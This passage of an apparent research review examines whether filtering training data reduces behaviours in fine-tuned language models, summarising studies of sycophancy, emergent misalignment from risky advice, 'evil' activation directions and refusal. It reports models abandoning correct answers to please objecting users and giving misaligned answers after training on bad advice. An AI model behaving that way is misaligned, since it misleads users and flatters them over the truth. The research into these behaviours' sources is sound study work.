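The largest reduction, 84 per cent, came from dropping every pair that included an answer from any of four of the 20 language models that had generated the data. This does not show that removing data by source model works better than removing single pairs. If all 20 models had supplied answers equally often, dropping four would have removed about 37 per cent of the data, far more than 30,000 pairs. The four models selected also differed between scoring methods.

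Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, filtered a set of volunteer-written conversations, 2 to 3 per cent of which were toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for "evil" answers from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its score for following instructions from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5 per cent of examples whose activations pointed least in an "evil" direction also gave a score of 67 for following instructions, but only 0.8 for evil. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, since that score tended to rise with the amount of data.

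### Behaviours that filtering did not reduce

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee report far less success. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents, a 1 per cent sample of the data its developers had used to turn it into an assistant. They studied seven behaviours, including refusing harmful requests, using bold type, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they scored the documents with a probe, a language-model judge, EK-FAC and a method that compares activations before and after fine-tuning. They then removed the top-scoring 10 or 25 per cent of documents, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing documents at random.

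Targeted removal clearly beat random removal only for refusal. About 0.2 per cent of the documents contained anything like "your feelings are valid", but removing 10 per cent of the data did not make the model say it less often. Deleting the bold markers from training documents did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems showed most of the same behaviours, but it used less bold type and validated feelings less often.

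Training on coding problems did not increase refusals. Refusals returned when Rosser and Lee combined the coding data with the quarter of documents that scored highest for refusal. The results of both adding and removing documents therefore suggest that the model learned to refuse from a limited part of the data.

The negative results are less certain. The small-scale model gave a usable answer only 49 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the released OLMo assistant, so a change in any behaviour may partly reflect a change in how often the model gives usable answers. Removing documents that a probe linked to ethical theories seemed to work, but the resulting model behaved like the one before fine-tuning on every measure. Each behaviour had only 100 test questions, so the standard error is 5 points for a rate near 50 per cent and about 7 points for the difference between two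 models. Moderate effects could easily go unnoticed. Rosser and Lee do not mention repeating the runs with other seeds.

The judge may also have had the wrong instructions. For every behaviour, it was prompted to ignore a document's topic and look for signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning, which have little to do with bold type.

One commenter on the post tried a quick replication with Claude's help and found that deleting bold markers did reduce bold type if the edits covered the right documents and not just the coding data. The same commenter found bold type in 69 per cent of the starting model's answers, compared with Rosser and Lee's 29 per cent, but warned that different test questions might explain the gap. Rosser and Lee accepted another objection from the comments, that the experiments provide no evidence about filtering pre-training data.

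A commenter also pointed out that OLMo's developers had already trained the starting model on data similar to the fine-tuning set. Filtering only the later data would leave that earlier source of the behaviour in place. Rosser and Lee had partly tested this by repeating the removals for two behaviours, starting from a checkpoint saved before that intermediate training. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, but less well than they had expected.

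Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, had little success reducing sycophancy by removing training data, and this failure is harder to attribute to the small size of an experiment. They asked OLMo 3 7B factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before DPO and 32 per cent after. They scored the preference pairs with Goodfire's probe method and removed up to 60,000 of the 260,000, but the rate fell only slightly.

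The pairs contain no visible examples of the assistant abandoning a right answer to please the user. Only 4 per cent are conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half of the data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the small Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, and the large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this part alone produced the behaviour at a rate of 35 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent when its labels were reversed.

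Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The log ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the trained models' rates. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the preferred answers raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between the writers seems to matter more than anything in the preferred answers.

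Harmless-looking data can affect other measures of safety too. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on ordinary instructions that don't mention safety raised its rate of unsafe answers from 40.75 to 44.85 per cent. When the data included harmless discussions of safety, the rate was 41.85 per cent. Differences this small could partly be noise.

### Scores tested against a known cause

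When filtering fails, the scores may be bad. To test their own scores, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a model on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 ordinary conversations. With each method, they then removed 6,000 examples from the mixture and retrained the model.

| Method of removal | Harmful examples left, of 6,000 | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7 |
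| Random | 2,981 | 13.9 |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2 |
| Activations | 1,942 | 6.1 |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7 |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0 |

The rates come from 800 answers each, so the difference between EK-FAC and random removal is only about one standard error. Removal based on activations left more harmful examples in the data than EK-FAC did, but led to half as much misalignment after retraining, so counting the harmful examples a method finds is not enough to evaluate it. The test was also easy for the judge, because all the harmful examples were about finance and came from a single dataset. Success here does not show that the judge could find the causes of a vague habit in 25,000 varied documents.

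Paulo and colleagues ran a similar test on equal parts good and bad advice, with the opposite result for EK-FAC. The safety classifier WildGuard was better at identifying the bad advice, with an AUC of 0.9998 against 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing those that WildGuard ranked highest. One possible reason EK-FAC did better in this test is that the output they used compares good and bad answers to the same question, which cancels much of what the answers have in common, such as being written in English.

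Kowal and colleagues address that problem by replacing the output with the strength of a concept in the model's activations. Their method, Concept Influence, estimates how much each training example strengthens a direction such as "evil". They tested it on four datasets, each half harmful, including bad medical advice and incorrect maths solutions. Filtering by Concept Influence changed the evil score more than filtering by ordinary influence functions did. Measuring how far a document's activations point in the evil direction was 20 times faster and often worked about as well. However, it sometimes failed completely on the incorrect maths solutions, which do not look evil.

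Training on a document that matches a harmful concept does not necessarily teach a model the harmful behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for internal features that produce misaligned answers when strengthened. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, raised the misalignment rate to 62 per cent, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice raised it to at most 35 per cent. They then searched a million web pages for those that most activated such features, and many of the pages they found were about villains, manipulation or domination.

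Fine-tuning on 1,000 of these texts never produced more than 4.6 per cent misaligned answers, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers 32 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages raised the rate to 10.4 per cent, with far fewer incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on random pages gave 4.0 per cent. Vetter and colleagues conclude that the pages' content accounts for most of the effect. That is true of Gemma 3, but the rates for Gemma 2 were 6.3 per cent with the selected pages and 3.8 per cent with random ones, so random pages produced more than half the effect. The pages also came from a public collection and may never have been in either model's training data.

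Reinforcement learning makes attribution even harder, because the model generates its own training examples. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for answering a made-up word with another made-up word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded answers from training had lowered the rate of this behaviour by 15 to 35 points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect. Gradient methods appeared to find this known cause, since the training examples they ranked highest included the rewarded answers more than four times as often as expected by chance.

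But ranking training steps by gradient size, ignoring behaviour entirely, worked as well or better on two of three seeds. The algorithm learns only when answers to the same prompt receive different rewards, and the planted bonus created such differences. The methods had found the steps where the model learned most, not the answers responsible for the behaviour. Attempts to identify individual answers gave different results with each seed, and even with a new sample of answers from the same model.

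Subset regression would avoid the confusion with gradient size, but it would need many runs because results vary widely between them. Three runs with identical settings ended with the behaviour in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of test answers, a standard deviation of 30 points. Detecting even a 15-point effect at two standard errors would take about 64 runs. It would also be more practical to include or exclude whole prompts than single answers, because leaving out one answer changes what the model writes afterwards.

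### Telling the explanations apart

Filtering may fail because the scores miss the few documents that matter. Alternatively, many documents may each contribute a little, or many may each be enough on their own, like the ten duplicates in the earlier example. It is also possible that the behaviour was in the model before fine-tuning and almost any training as an assistant brings it out. In simple versions of these cases, random subsets would give the following results:

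| Explanation | Behaviour as subsets shrink | Slopes at inclusion fraction 0.5 | Slopes at a very small fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores miss a few important documents | falls steadily | large for those few | large for those few |
| Many documents each add a little | falls steadily | small for many | small for many |
| Many documents are each enough | level, then falls | near zero | larger for those documents |
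| Already present before fine-tuning | level, then falls | near zero | larger for all documents alike |

The regression's main advantage is that it can test the first explanation without relying on any score. Grouping the documents by subject would make this practical, although the 120 runs planned earlier for 20 groups would rise to about 300 at an inclusion probability of one tenth. These runs could also reveal interactions between types of example, which Paulo and colleagues note their influence scores cannot do.

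Blank and colleagues come close to such an experiment, since they trained on the full preference data and on each of its two main parts separately. The sycophancy rate was 12 per cent with neither part, 35 per cent with the Qwen answers alone and 32 per cent with the full data. In the other part, GPT-4.1 had chosen between answers from many models. With that part alone, the rate rose less than half as much as with the full data, so it stayed below 22 per cent. If we ignore 10,000 further pairs in the full data, the Banzhaf values, which equal the Shapley values when there are only two units, are more than 16.5 points for the Qwen part and less than 3.5 for the other. Treating large groups as units thus reveals a source that filtering single pairs missed.

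Sycophancy in OLMo 3 therefore fits a case where many documents each add a little. The bad career advice is closer to a case where any one of many documents would be enough, although some are clearly worse than others. Refusal and the harmful compliance in OLMo 2 depend much more on documents that can be identified with a good score.

The sources of the other behaviours in Rosser and Lee's study are less clear. As they removed more documents to reduce both-sides framing, it declined at the same rate whether the documents were chosen by the judge or at random. That suggests many documents each contribute a little, but it could also mean that a model with less training is a worse assistant. Rosser and Lee lean towards the view that most of these behaviours were already present. One commenter compared the results to experiments in which a hidden preference survives the removal of every example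 that seems related to it. The commenter combined the idea of many small contributions with that of existing behaviours, suggesting that signs of a persona run through all the text and that training on them strengthens everything that goes with that persona.

Regression could not settle this disagreement, because if every coding problem makes a model slightly more likely to present both sides, the outcomes are the same whether the problems teach the habit or bring out an existing one. Distinguishing the two requires testing the starting model, before any fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee cut off the released assistant's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the starting model continue them. It showed most of the behaviours, but refusing and validating feelings seemed to be new. Validating feelings would therefore be a good first test for subset regression, because the model seems to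 learn it during fine-tuning, yet none of the four scoring methods found documents whose removal reduced it.
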